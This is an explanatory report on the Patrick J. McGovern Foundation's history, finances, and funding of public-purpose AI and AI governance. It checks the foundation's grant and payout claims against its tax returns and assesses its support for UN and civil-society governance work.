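# The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and its funding of AI for public purposes and AI governance

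## What is the McGovern Foundation, and how did it come to fund AI?

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a Boston philanthropy that gives grants and some hands-on technical help to organisations working with artificial intelligence (AI) and data. It held about $1.5 billion at the end of 2024. Its money originally came from Patrick J. McGovern, the founder of the technology publisher International Data Group (IDG). The foundation says it supports public-purpose AI, meaning AI built or used to meet social needs, with the affected communities having a say in its design and oversight.

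US law treats the McGovern Foundation as a private foundation, a charity that gets its money mainly from one source, such as a family or a company, rather than from the public. Such a foundation usually funds its grants with the returns on an endowment, a pool of invested money. Each year it must pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets and file Form 990-PF, a public tax return that lists its assets, spending and grants, and its trustees' names and pay. *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, an entry in the database of charity returns run by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, collects the figures by year.

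Revenue and expenses alone can mislead, because revenue leaves out changes in the value of investments the foundation still holds. In 2024 the foundation had revenue of $8.3 million and expenses of $78.0 million, yet its net assets rose by about $50 million. A rise in the value of those investments (about $120 million, if nothing else affected net assets) presumably made up the difference. Investments can also lose value, which presumably explains why net assets fell by $263 million in 2022, when spending exceeded revenue by only $61 million.

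### The IDG fortune

Harry McCracken, a former editor of IDG's magazine *PCWorld*, wrote *The Legacy of Patrick J. McGovern* for the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's website, so its portrait of the founder is fond. But it helps to explain the foundation's later interests. As a teenager in Philadelphia, McGovern borrowed a library book called *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, in which the scientist Edmund Berkeley described computers as a way to amplify the human brain. McGovern then built a machine that never made a mistake at tic-tac-toe. People disliked playing against it, so he rewired it to make occasional mistakes.

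The machine helped him win a scholarship to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studied biophysics. After graduating in 1959, he went to work for Berkeley, who published the first magazine about computers. McGovern noticed there that computer companies badly wanted facts about their market but could get very few. In 1964 he started a research firm to supply them, International Data Corporation (IDC), and in 1967 he added a weekly newspaper, *Computerworld*. The two grew into IDG, which eventually put out 300 print publications and reached 90 countries. China was the foreign market that mattered most to him. IDG set up a joint venture there in 1980, and McGovern made 130 trips to the country.

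His largest gift while he was alive went to brain research. In 2000 he and his wife, Lore Harp McGovern, pledged $350 million to set up the McGovern Institute for Brain Research at MIT, and in 2011 they agreed to give three Chinese universities $10 million each for sister institutes. He died in March 2014.

The company then needed a buyer. The deal announced in January 2017 split the business in two (AIwire, *China Oceanwide and IDG Capital Announce Agreement to Acquire IDG*, 2017). China Oceanwide, a private Beijing conglomerate, would control the publishing and market research arms. IDG Capital, an investment firm that began in 1993 as IDG's venture business in China, would control the venture arm. The US committee that reviews foreign investment had already cleared the deal, and the sale went through in March 2017. Walter Boyd, IDG's chairman, said the choice of buyers balanced the company's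 interests with McGovern's plans for his foundation, which the proceeds would fund.

The tax returns show the money landing.

| Fiscal year to | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | $0 | $409 | $216 |
| June 2015 | $12.0 million | $9.7 million | $1.7 million |
| June 2016 | $0 | $1.2 million | $0.9 million |
| June 2017 | $1,151.0 million | $217.3 million | $944.5 million |
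| June 2018 | $217.8 million | $11.0 million | $1,204.4 million |
| June 2019 | $4.6 million | $14.1 million | $1,260.2 million |
| June 2020 | $0 | $28.5 million | $1,267.3 million |

The buyers did not disclose what they paid for IDG, so the $1.151 billion is not necessarily the sale price. But most of it almost certainly came from the sale, given the timing and the promise that the proceeds would go to the foundation.

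The table also helps explain why accounts disagree about when the foundation began. The tax ruling that made it an exempt charity dates from 1990, but for years it had almost no money. In June 2014, three months after McGovern's death, it owned $216. People who give 2014 as the starting date are counting from his death. The foundation received its first real money and made its first real grants in the fiscal year that ended in June 2015, and *Artificial Intelligence and Data Science Are Top of Mind*, a philanthropy news article of April 2021, gives 2015 as the founding date. *Vilas Dhar*, the National Center for Family Philanthropy's profile of the foundation's president, gives 2017, when the sale made the foundation rich. That date is the most useful for the history of its AI funding, because before then it had almost nothing to spend.

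### From neuroscience to AI

According to the sale announcement, the new foundation would support "neuroscience and IT for the benefit of humanity", a fair summary of what McGovern had cared about. AI was not yet its stated purpose.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation introduced a new vision of AI and data science for social good in the same announcement that named Vilas Dhar its "inaugural president." The appointment probably dates from the second half of 2020, because the announcement places the months of early COVID-19 grants in the previous fiscal year, which ended in June 2020, and Dhar was signing a merger as president by March 2021. Elizabeth McGovern, the founder's daughter, is listed as president of the board in the foundation's 2017 and 2018 returns, but Dhar was the first person from outside the family to hold the title. Melinda Cantor, a hired executive director, had run the staff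 just before him.

Dhar had already joined the board as a trustee in the fiscal year to June 2017. He was paid $12,500 for that year, a quarter of the $50,000 he received for the next, which suggests that he arrived in about April 2017, at the same time as the sale money. He had studied computer science and bioengineering at the University of Illinois, founded two social enterprises and held a fellowship on social change at Harvard. *Vilas Dhar*, a profile from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank where he was a fellow, describes research on whether society is ready for an age of AI and on the "resilient institutions" that could protect people in it.

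Dhar used the same phrase when he explained why he took the job. He said that a digital revolution driven by machine learning was already under way, and that a broad coalition should build resilient institutions that could turn the technology to the common good. The foundation said that it would hire its own AI and data experts and share their skills with its partners. It also wanted to bring together academics, government and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as charities and rights groups) to work out the ethical frameworks that the technology would need. The foundation was therefore interested from the first day in how society governs AI, as well as in using it. This agenda looks very much like one that Dhar brought with him, though the board had known him for three years and must have had a good idea of what to expect from him.

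It is less clear why the foundation dropped neuroscience. The announcement gives reasons for taking up AI but none for leaving brain research, which it mentions only in a line about past grants. The trustees may have felt that brain research already had enough McGovern money, at MIT and in China, but that is a guess. The founder's son, Patrick McGovern III, presented the new direction as his father's own, since his father had believed early on that technology could improve people's lives. L. Rafael Reif, then president of MIT, said much the same. This is somewhat plausible, since the elder McGovern became fascinated by computers through a book called *Giant Brains* and probably would not have found AI a strange cause. Still, the foundation kept only the technology half of his stated mission, narrowed it to AI and data, and dropped the neuroscience half.

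The switch was relatively easy because the foundation had little existing programme to dismantle, and Dhar was mostly deciding how to use money it had hardly begun to spend. According to the announcement, the foundation had made more than $280 million in grants since 2015, in neuroscience and information technology. The charitable disbursements in the table total almost exactly that, $282 million, but $217 million of it went out in the year to June 2017. Over the next two years the foundation paid out $25 million in total from an endowment of about $1.2 billion, far below the 5% a year that the law normally requires. A foundation can count a surplus payout from one year towards the minimum for the next five, which is probably how it could give so little. The new plan was to commit $60–65 million a year, or roughly 5% of the endowment.

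### The Cloudera merger

Within months, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation acted on its promise to hire experts. On 30 March 2021 it signed an agreement to absorb the Cloudera Foundation, a charity that the Silicon Valley data company Cloudera had set up in 2017. The Cloudera Foundation brought a $9 million endowment, $3 million in existing grants and five staff, who were to join the McGovern Foundation's thirteen in Boston.

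The Cloudera Foundation's five staff mattered more to the McGovern Foundation than its $9 million. The money was 0.6% of $1.5 billion, an amount the McGovern Foundation could have earned in an ordinary month on the markets, but the five people joined a staff of thirteen. Unlike most grantmakers, the Cloudera Foundation had a team that worked with charities on their data. It had tried this with a handful of organisations, including the Urban Institute, a Washington research group, and the Invisible Institute, a Chicago newsroom. It had also helped Women's World Banking, which promotes financial services for women in poorer countries, build tools to predict how women's access to finance would develop.

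In *Letter from President Vilas Dhar*, Dhar traced the idea for the merger to a long walk with Claudia Juech, the Cloudera Foundation's chief executive, at a conference on responsible AI in Bellagio, Italy, more than a year earlier. They talked for hours about how civil society could take part in the shift to data and AI. Formal merger talks began in November 2020. Dhar believed that companies were using data science to remake their industries while nonprofits fell behind, and that money alone would not close the gap, since a charity with no data staff may not know what to buy or whom to hire.

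Juech moved to the McGovern Foundation to run a new programme, Data and Society, which offered nonprofits three kinds of help. They could get a short "accelerator" project to draw something useful out of a dataset they already had, enter a partnership of several years to build their own ability to handle data, or send staff to public workshops. The programme aimed to help up to 100 nonprofits, compared with seven in Cloudera's pilot. Because a small team can work directly with only so many organisations, Juech put more weight on tools and worked examples that any nonprofit could use. Dhar called the result a hybrid, neither purely a foundation nor a technology company.

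Part of the hybrid has lasted. The programme's name no longer appears in job titles, and its head, Juech, is listed among the senior staff in the returns for 2021 and 2022 but not in the one for 2023. The technical staff remain. In late November 2026, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Team* listed 23 staff, six of whom build software or manage its development. Hazem Mahmoud, who leads that group, used to work for Cloudera's corporate clients. His title changed from director of data solutions to director of products and services between the 2023 and 2024 returns, which fits Juech's point about tools that many charities can share.

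### Who governs it now

Five trustees sat on the board in 2024, the latest year for which ProPublica has a return. Patrick McGovern III was chair and his sister Elizabeth McGovern was treasurer and clerk. The vice chair, Steven Verbinski, is very likely family as well, since he shares a surname with the founder's sister, Laurette Verbinski, and joined the board as she left it. That would give the family three of the five votes. The other two trustees were Dhar and Suzanne DiBianca, an executive at the software company Salesforce, who joined at about the same time. Elizabeth McGovern chaired the board in 2019, her brother from 2020 to 2022, Verbinski in 2023, and her brother again in 2024. Each trustee received $100,000 in 2024 except Dhar, who was paid $821,376 as president.

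Four of the group's five members have served since 2017, through the arrival of the money and the foundation's turn to AI. Dhar has become the foundation's public face, with outside posts including a seat on a United Nations advisory body on AI.

Vivian Schiller became chief executive in 2026, a title that nobody holds in the earlier returns, while Dhar stayed on as president. Aspen Digital (2026), the technology and media programme of the Aspen Institute, was still quoting Schiller as its executive director on 6 April, so she moved between then and late November. She has worked more in news than in philanthropy or computing. She ran the US public broadcaster NPR and the website of *The New York Times*, and was head of news at Twitter before she founded Aspen Digital. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Vivian Schiller* also lists her as a director of the Scott Trust, which owns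 *The Guardian*.

The foundation's strategy does not seem to have changed since Schiller's appointment. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *About President Vilas S. Dhar* still describes the organisation as one of the largest funders of AI for public purpose, with more than $500 million in commitments under his leadership. The staff list places policy work and government relations in the Office of the President, so Dhar probably keeps the outward-facing role while Schiller runs the organisation.

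## How much does it give, and what does the money pay for?

The foundation has spent between $73 million and $76 million a year on charitable work since 2022. Nearly nine-tenths of that goes to grants, mostly of a few hundred thousand dollars each, and the rest pays for the foundation's own staff and programmes. The disbursements and assets below come from ProPublica, and the legal minimums come from Grantable, a database for fundraisers that uses the same tax returns.

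| Year | Charitable disbursements | Legal minimum payout | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $43.1 million | – | $1.66 billion |
| 2022 | $73.7 million | $74.9 million | $1.39 billion |
| 2023 | $73.7 million | $70.4 million | $1.48 billion |
| 2024 | $73.4 million | $73.8 million | $1.53 billion |

Spending levelled off because the foundation pays out roughly what the 5% rule requires. From 2022 to 2024 the law required $219.1 million in total, and the foundation paid out $220.8 million. It fell slightly short in 2022 and 2024, which is allowed because a foundation has until the end of the following year to pay each year's minimum. Grants and the reasonable costs of running charitable programmes both count towards the minimum.

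The jump in 2022 probably also has a legal cause. The surplus from the $217 million payout in the year to June 2017 could count toward the 5% requirement for only five tax years. The foundation moved the end of its tax year from June to December, so the six months to December 2020 counted as one of the five. The surplus would then have expired at the end of 2021, and from 2022 the foundation had to meet the whole 5% with new spending.

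The 2025 figure fits the same pattern. The foundation announced $75.8 million, and 5% of its net assets at the end of 2024 was $76.0 million. The trustees choose what to fund, but for now the value of the investments largely determines the total. The trustees could spend faster, which would shrink the endowment.

### The $75.8 million for 2025

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* (2025), which announces that year's giving, describes "$75.8 million in charitable spend across 149 grants". The foundation lists the amount of every grant, and they add up to $63,418,833, not the $75.8 million this wording suggests. The average grant is therefore about $426,000, rather than $509,000.

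If 2025 was like 2024, somewhat more than half of the other $12.4 million covered the foundation's own costs, and the rest went to grants it didn't list. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) gives a headline figure of $73.5 million but lists grants worth $62.2 million. According to Grantable, the foundation's tax return for that year shows $66.2 million in grants paid, so the foundation left about $4 million in grants off its list. Another $7.2 million of its charitable disbursements were not grants, and presumably paid for staff, technical work and other running costs. Together, these two amounts account for almost all of the difference between the headline figure and the listed grants.

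Most of the unlisted money in 2024 seems to have gone to Fidelity's charitable fund, which received two gifts of about $1.1 million each, and the Boston Foundation, which received one of about $1.1 million. The return includes all three gifts, but the public list has none of them. Fidelity's fund holds accounts for donors, who recommend later which charities should get the money. A gift to the fund counts as a grant in the year that the McGovern Foundation makes it, but the foundation's return need not show where the money ends up. The largest grant in an earlier return, probably the one for 2022, was also to Fidelity's fund, for $2.3 million, according to GrantExec, another site for grant seekers.

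"Charitable spend" is a fair name for the headline figure, which closely matches the tax return in the one year where both are available, but the figure is not a total of grants. *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (Cheney, 2025), published by the development news site Devex, reported it as more than $75 million in AI grantmaking, which overstates the listed grants by about a fifth.

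Not all the grants are for AI. About 20 of the 149 descriptions, covering between $8 million and $9 million, mention neither AI nor machine learning. For example, one grant of $650,000 restores access to US federal climate data, and another of $750,000 spreads a technical standard among businesses. Some of the 2024 grants were even further from AI, including $250,000 to Oxfam for emergency relief in Gaza and the West Bank, $500,000 for healthier corner shops, and $45,000 to a video company for films about the foundation and two of its grantees.

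### The $500 million claim

In the 2025 announcement, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also claimed "$500 million in grants over the past decade", which is hard to match to its tax returns. Charitable disbursements from July 2014 to the end of 2024 come to $566 million, or about $642 million with the 2025 figure added. Excluding the $217 million from the year to June 2017 lowers that larger total to about $424 million. The foundation may have rounded down, or left out part of the 2017 money along with its own running costs.

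That one year matters a great deal because it came before the foundation turned to AI. The return's summary figures do not name the recipients. Some of the money may have gone towards McGovern's old $350 million pledge to MIT's brain institute, which would fit the foundation's stated interest in neuroscience at the time, but this is a guess.

Cheney called the $500 million the foundation's total grantmaking. The foundation gives the figure in the same sentence where it says it is among the largest supporters of public-purpose AI. Readers could mistakenly conclude that all the money went to AI, though the foundation does not explicitly say so.

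A better estimate of the AI money starts in July 2020, around the time Vilas Dhar became president. Disbursements from then to the end of 2025 were about $360 million. If nine-tenths of that went to grants, as in 2024, the foundation has given roughly $320 million in grants since it took up AI, not all of them for AI. These figures also cast doubt on the claim in the foundation's profile of Dhar that it has made more than $500 million in commitments under his leadership. Another year at the current pace would bring total disbursements to only about $435 million. Promises of future grants could account for some of the difference, but probably not much, since the foundation's total liabilities at the end of 2024 were $8.3 million.

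### What the 2025 grants pay for

The foundation does not sort its list of grants by field, so the table below puts each grant in one field, according to the main purpose in its one-line description.

| Field | Grants | Amount | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, nature and farming | 27 | $14.2 million | 22% | Climate Policy Radar, tools for analysing climate laws ($1 million) |
| AI governance and rights | 24 | $10.7 million | 17% | Amnesty International, work on automated government and AI advocacy ($750,000) |
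| Journalism and public information | 24 | $9.8 million | 15% | Thomson Reuters Foundation, responsible use of AI in newsrooms ($750,000) |
| AI literacy and education | 23 | $8.2 million | 13% | Generation, AI lessons for particular professions ($600,000) |
| Health | 18 | $8.2 million | 13% | Jhpiego, scoring of HIV patients' risk in Nigeria ($700,000) |
| Crisis response | 10 | $4.6 million | 7% | World Bank, early warning of food crises ($720,000) |
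| Work, justice, housing and other | 23 | $7.7 million | 12% | Recidiviz, tools for state prison systems ($850,000) |

The governance total covers 24 grants that aim to shape how society governs AI or to protect people from harm by AI. Three of them are doubtful: HealthAI, which helps countries regulate medical AI and could go under health; Thorn, which works on guardrails against AI-generated images of child abuse; and AI4All, which collects young people's views on governance through storytelling. Dropping them would lower the total to $9.5 million, or 15% of the listed money. Three other grants use AI to study court cases or human rights law. They are in the last row because they do nothing to govern AI itself, but counting them as governance would raise the total to $11.9 million, or 19%. On any reasonable count, the foundation spends several times as much on using and explaining AI as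 on governing it.

No field or grantee dominates the funding. The largest grant, $1.25 million to the Aspen Institute, is only 2% of the listed total. The smallest, $50,000, pays for a tool that helps young people with disabilities complete tasks on websites they could not otherwise use.

Much of the applied work is fairly traditional prediction. Direct Relief, a medical charity, is building a system to forecast which supplies a disaster area will need. QED Foundation forecasts stocks of HIV medicine and looks for anomalies in the supply chain. Several conservation and climate grants fund the use of AI to interpret images, including a $122,500 grant for spotting bark beetle attacks on California's giant sequoias in satellite surveys.

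Other grantees use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search documents or to talk with people. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists received $600,000 to improve Datashare, its software for searching large collections of files. Digital Green received the same amount for an advice service for small farmers. ProPublica received $150,000 for tools to manage confidential tips and search investigative data.

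Most of the journalism money supports the business and craft of news, including fundraising tools and revenue forecasts for nonprofit newsrooms. A smaller part helps journalists cover AI, including $400,000 to the AP Fund for Journalism. The literacy grants reach groups as varied as Nigerian communities, Brazilian teachers and rural American workers. They usually support teaching people what AI systems can do and how to use them sensibly, though some of the money pays for ordinary computing lessons.

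The harm a mistake could do also varies a lot. A poor forecast of food waste costs somebody money, while a poor tool in a prison system or an HIV clinic could seriously harm people who had no say in its use. The foundation's principle that affected communities should help design and oversee AI matters most in cases like these, but the one-line grant descriptions rarely cover how grantees will apply it. The description of Recidiviz's grant, for instance, is "ethical AI tooling in service of rehabilitation", which leaves out what part prisoners would play.

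### Help from the technical staff

Besides money, the foundation offers grantees time with its own technologists, a practice that grew after the Cloudera merger. The foundation says these teams advise on data governance (rules about who may use an organisation's data, and for what), AI model evaluation, risk assessment, and how an organisation should adapt to the technology.

The help that staff can give is limited, because the six people who build software or manage its development cannot work closely with 145 organisations a year. According to Impala, a fundraising database, grants made up 85% of the foundation's expenses in 2024 and salaries and benefits 7%, with a total payroll of roughly $5.5 million. That payroll also covers the president, the finance office and the grant managers.

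The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's website lists two software products, Grant Guardian and JournaPilot. Grant Guardian uses AI to help grantmakers check the finances of charities they might fund, which otherwise means working through tax returns and audited accounts by hand. Its users are therefore mainly other funders, though charities might benefit indirectly if the checks became quicker and less burdensome. The tool itself needs careful checking, because a financially sound charity could lose a grant if its accounts were misread.

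The foundation also tries to influence other funders. It runs Fund.AI, a gathering on AI and philanthropy that drew more than 150 foundations. The foundation says the gathering "unlocked tens of millions in new investment" for nonprofits building AI, but it gives no breakdown of that sum, and some of the money might have reached those nonprofits anyway.

### Two grants and their results

Open Climate Fix, a British nonprofit, received $900,000 in 2025 to forecast renewable energy for electricity grids in India, after $750,000 for similar work in 2024. A grid operator must match supply to demand from minute to minute, and the output of solar panels falls when clouds pass over. If the operator cannot predict the fall, it keeps other power stations, often coal or gas, ready to fill in. A better forecast lets it keep fewer of them running and use more solar power.

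Jacaranda Health works on pregnancy and childbirth in Africa. In 2024 it received $400,000 to improve PROMPTS, its messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers, partly by adding multilingual language models. In 2025 it received $600,000 to expand its AI tools for maternal health and for health workers. The benefit here would depend on more steps. The model has to interpret a mother's question correctly and detect a dangerous symptom, somebody has to give her good advice, and she has to reach a clinic that can treat her.

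Both projects are plausible, and both can be tested. A test of Open Climate Fix would compare its errors with those of the forecast the Indian grid would otherwise have used, then measure how much standby power the operator saved. Jacaranda would need a trial comparing mothers who have the service with similar mothers who do not, and a separate check on what the language models add to the older version of the service. The foundation's two announcements describe what the money is for but contain no such results for any grantee.

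The foundation renewed and enlarged both grants, but this is weak evidence that they are working, because renewal is common. Of the 145 organisations on the 2025 list, 84 were also on the 2024 list. More than a dozen of the grants have the same description as the year before, word for word, perhaps because they are instalments of longer awards, so the lists don't show what the first year's money achieved.

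The foundation does pay for some evaluation. Audere, which makes digital health tools, received $750,000 in 2025 to develop methods for testing and improving health services that run on language models. If these methods work, they could be useful to many of the foundation's other health grantees.

### How it chooses grantees

Charities cannot apply for grants without an invitation. GrantExec says the foundation "only funds pre-selected organizations", which is close to the wording of a box on Form 990-PF that the foundation presumably ticked. Impala also describes the foundation as invitation-only, and finds that its grants go mainly to organisations in California, Massachusetts and Washington, D.C. Many of those organisations work in Africa, Asia or Latin America, but being based near American funders probably helps them get grants.

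The foundation wants communities to have more power over AI, yet it gives most of them no way to ask for its money. It may never consider a good group that nobody at the foundation has met. Outsiders also cannot see which organisations it turned down or why, so they cannot judge whether it chose well.

Funding by invitation has some advantages. Open competitions create a lot of work for charities, nearly all of it wasted, and a staff of 23 could not read thousands of proposals with much care. Invitations are not limited to the previous year's recipients, since 61 of the organisations on the 2025 list were not on the 2024 list. The foundation also publishes the recipient, purpose and amount of most of its grants within the year, well before its tax return comes out.

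Still, five of the six outside figures whom the foundation quotes in its last two announcements led organisations, or programmes within them, that received its grants in the same year. The exception is Abhishek Singh, who heads the Indian government's AI programme. Grantees know the work best, but they also have good reason to speak well of their funder. Vivian Schiller praised the foundation's giving in the 2025 announcement while still working at the Aspen Institute, which received the largest grant of that year. This need not mean anything improper, and Aspen had received the same amount the year before.

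Outsiders must rely largely on the foundation and its grantees to learn how the work is going. The invitation-only model would worry them less if the foundation published independent evaluations of even a few of its larger grants.

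## How does it try to strengthen AI governance?

The foundation mainly pays for governance capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge, tools and institutions that a government or civil society group needs to take part in AI governance. AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and practices that societies use to decide how to build and use AI.

The reasoning is roughly that a few companies and governments are making the big decisions about AI, and that those decisions will be hard to undo. People who have no part in writing rules tend to end up with rules that serve somebody else. Poorer states and affected communities often have no part because they lack experts and institutions. Money can pay for both, which can help these groups argue for their own interests.

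In *Future of AI is a governance question, not a technology race*, a February 2026 interview with Gulam Jeelani for the Indian newspaper *Mint*, Dhar said that companies innovate and governments regulate, but somebody must also build the organisations that apply AI to public purposes. He gave the example of an employer that can use AI either to double what its staff produce or to halve the staff, and said "the real question is who decides." In Context's *Q&A* (2025), he called the UN a promising place to settle such questions because it brings together governments that can pay for public AI, companies that know the technology and civil society groups that know what communities need.

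According to Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, 118 of the UN's 193 members have no voice in the seven most prominent international AI initiatives, and only seven members take part in all of them. Spending is also uneven. In a July 2026 speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure at nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year. He called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

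Capacity includes the ability to test AI systems as well as computing power. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (2026) summarises work by the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can get around the safety protections more easily in some of them. A health ministry that can write its own tests with native speakers could discover these problems before it buys a chatbot for its clinics.

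The later steps of the argument are weaker. A small country may lack influence because it has no leverage, and an excellent AI ministry would not change that. A government could also use its new skills to watch its citizens more closely, which is one reason to fund independent watchdogs as well. Dhar thinks the next five years will set the path for decades, which leaves little time to build an institution.

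It is also unclear how many people outside government prioritize capacity-building. Governments were the only group to put it first in more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN's consultations on AI governance, according to the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (2026). Governments may know best what they lack, but they would also receive much of the funding for it.

### Grants to public bodies

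In 2025 the foundation gave $1 million to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which had opened that January, to develop "institutional blueprints for AI centres to bridge the AI divide". Such a blueprint would presumably set out what a national or regional centre should do, whom it should employ and how it could cover its costs. The work fits a UN plan to link such centres in a network. By July 2026, Guterres said, more than 20 countries had nominated centres to join.

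As of September 2026, UN ODET's *News and Resources*, a running list of the office's work, did not include any of the blueprints. The office may still be writing them, or may have shared drafts with governments privately. It opened a laboratory in Valencia in May 2026 to compare how countries govern AI, and in July it agreed to work with the African Telecommunications Union on AI capacity. Both projects could use the blueprints, but the office's short notices don't connect either project to the grant.

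The foundation gave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, $1.5 million in 2024, one of the three largest grants on that year's list. The money was for advancing ethical AI governance through civil society networks, policy frameworks and shared knowledge. UNESCO's member states had adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools UNESCO then produced to help governments apply it, including a method for assessing whether a country is ready to develop AI responsibly.

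Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, said in the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 2024 announcement that UNESCO was putting the Recommendation into practice in over 60 countries. She credited the foundation with helping to ensure that civil society took part. The country figure describes the reach of UNESCO's programme, to which the foundation was one contributor. Her claim about civil society is closer to the grant's purpose, and a list of the groups that took part in each country would help to test it.

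In 2024 the foundation gave $500,000 to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, for an index to guide its members' AI policies. That year it also gave $1 million, through an intermediary, to support a programme on responsible technology at the US National Science Foundation, a federal agency.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grants $250,000 to the NYU Center* (2026) describes a newer grant with a more definite product, a guide for ministers and judges who are deciding how to use AI in courts and legal services. The center's Pathfinders initiative will write the guide over six months with the Justice Action Coalition, an alliance of 19 countries and 24 organisations. Pathfinders will then help three national governments adapt it and prepare pilot projects. The center announced the grant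 in September 2026, so the guide is probably due around March 2027. After that, outsiders can check whether the three governments used it and whether anything changed for people in their courts.

### Watchdogs and regional groups

Amnesty International received $750,000 in 2024 for its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which helps civil society groups examine AI systems and seek redress for the harm they cause. It received the same amount in 2025 for its work on automated government and a new global advocacy strategy. If a welfare office uses software to flag likely fraud and a claimant loses her benefits, she and her lawyer probably can't tell whether the software made a mistake. Challenging the decision requires obtaining the records, testing them for bias and turning the results into a complaint that a court or minister will take seriously, and few local charities can do all of this.

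The foundation gave the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy group, $300,000 in 2024 and $500,000 in 2025 for its AI Governance Lab. The first grant was to advance civil society's interests in AI governance, and the second was to make the lab a "global hub" for the field. Such a lab can help rights groups when debates over rules turn technical, because they have far fewer engineers than companies do.

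These grants could put the foundation in an awkward position, since it also pays for tools that governments use on people. In 2025 it gave more to Recidiviz's prison software than to Amnesty's work on automated government. If Amnesty or another watchdog criticised a prison tool, the developer might be a fellow grantee. Funding both is arguably to the foundation's credit, provided the watchdogs feel free to criticise other grantees.

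The regional grants are smaller. Lawyers Hub, based in Kenya, received $250,000 in 2024 and $300,000 in 2025 for its Africa AI Policy Lab. Its chief executive, Linda Bonyo, said the foundation had helped it connect with policymakers, companies and civil society to steer national AI policy, but she did not name a policy that had changed. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, received $250,000 in 2025 to expand a regional training programme on AI governance. Fundación Karisma received $200,000 to start a Latin American coalition on the use of technology in welfare systems, and LAPIN, a Brazilian policy laboratory, received $250,000 for work that includes amplifying indigenous voices.

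Together these four groups received $1 million in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank that already has access to power, received the same amount alone, for tools to help policymakers think ahead about AI. This is a strange split for a funder whose theory is that excluded people need a voice, although small groups can't always absorb large grants and money buys more in Nairobi than in New York.

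In its two latest grant announcements, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation does not name any law, court ruling or official decision that resulted from these grants. There may still have been some. Policy usually has many causes, and a group that quietly advises a ministry may not want to publicize its role. An audit that a court relied on, or a clause that a ministry took from a grantee's draft, would be much better evidence of the grants' effect than praise from grantees.

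### The UN advisory body

Dhar had a more direct route to influence through the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. The UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* describes 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations. They worked for 12 months from October 2023.

In September 2024, the United Nations published the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which made seven recommendations. The UN has since carried out three of them, at least in some form, and started on two more.

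| Recommendation | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | 40 members took office in February 2026; preliminary report in July 2026, full report due in 2027 |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance | First meeting in Geneva in July 2026; the next in New York in 2027 |
| AI office in the UN secretariat | ODET opened in January 2025, with a remit wider than AI |
| Capacity development network | More than 20 countries have nominated centres |
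| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal |
| AI standards exchange | No launch in UN ODET's timeline |
| Global AI data framework | No launch in UN ODET's timeline |

The last two rows do not necessarily mean that nothing has happened, because other UN agencies also work on standards and data. Some of the completed items differ from the original plan. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the advisory body wanted the policy dialogue to meet twice a year, but the UN has set up a yearly one.

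This is a good record for a UN report, and Hickok and colleagues say it helped bring about the panel and the dialogue. But the final report's own effect is hard to judge because of its timing. The body released it on 19 September 2024, three days before world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which Guterres credits with giving the UN its mandate. Governments had already been negotiating the compact for months. If the body influenced them, it probably did so mostly through its interim report and its members' conversations with diplomats.

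Dhar's own contribution is even harder to isolate. He was one of 39 members of the UN AI Advisory Body, all serving in a personal capacity. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, reflects a majority consensus, and members did not have to endorse every point. The foundation says that Dhar "shaped international policy discussions", and he told Jeelani that the foundation is one of the main advisers to the multilateral system. Both claims may be true, but his seat on the body is weak evidence for them.

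Hickok and colleagues at the Center for AI and Digital Policy say that the center also informed the advisory body's recommendations by sending it a five-point plan, which included an international panel on AI. The foundation gave the center $500,000 in 2024 and $300,000 in 2025, though the center may have written the plan without any of the foundation's money. The foundation's president sat on the advisory body that received the plan.

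### The Caribbean centre and Fund.AI

The foundation says its work outside the UN included advising on the creation of the Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Innovation Centre in Trinidad and Tobago. It doesn't say what it advised or which advice the centre's founders followed. Neither of its last two grant lists includes money for the centre, so it may have contributed only staff time. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* names an AI innovation centre at the University of the West Indies as a possible member of the UN's capacity network. This may be a different centre, despite the similar name.

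Fund.AI, the foundation's gathering for other funders, could matter more, since even a small shift in their funding might exceed anything the foundation could spend alone. However, the foundation says the new investment it credits to the gathering went to nonprofits "building frontier AI applications", which suggests the gathering has done more for the use of AI than for its governance.

### The AI summits

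Governments have held a series of AI summits since the first at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Shortly before that summit, but separately from it, the foundation backed the AI Safety Fund, an initiative of leading AI companies and donors. The foundation's 2024 and 2025 grant lists do not label any payment as a summit commitment.

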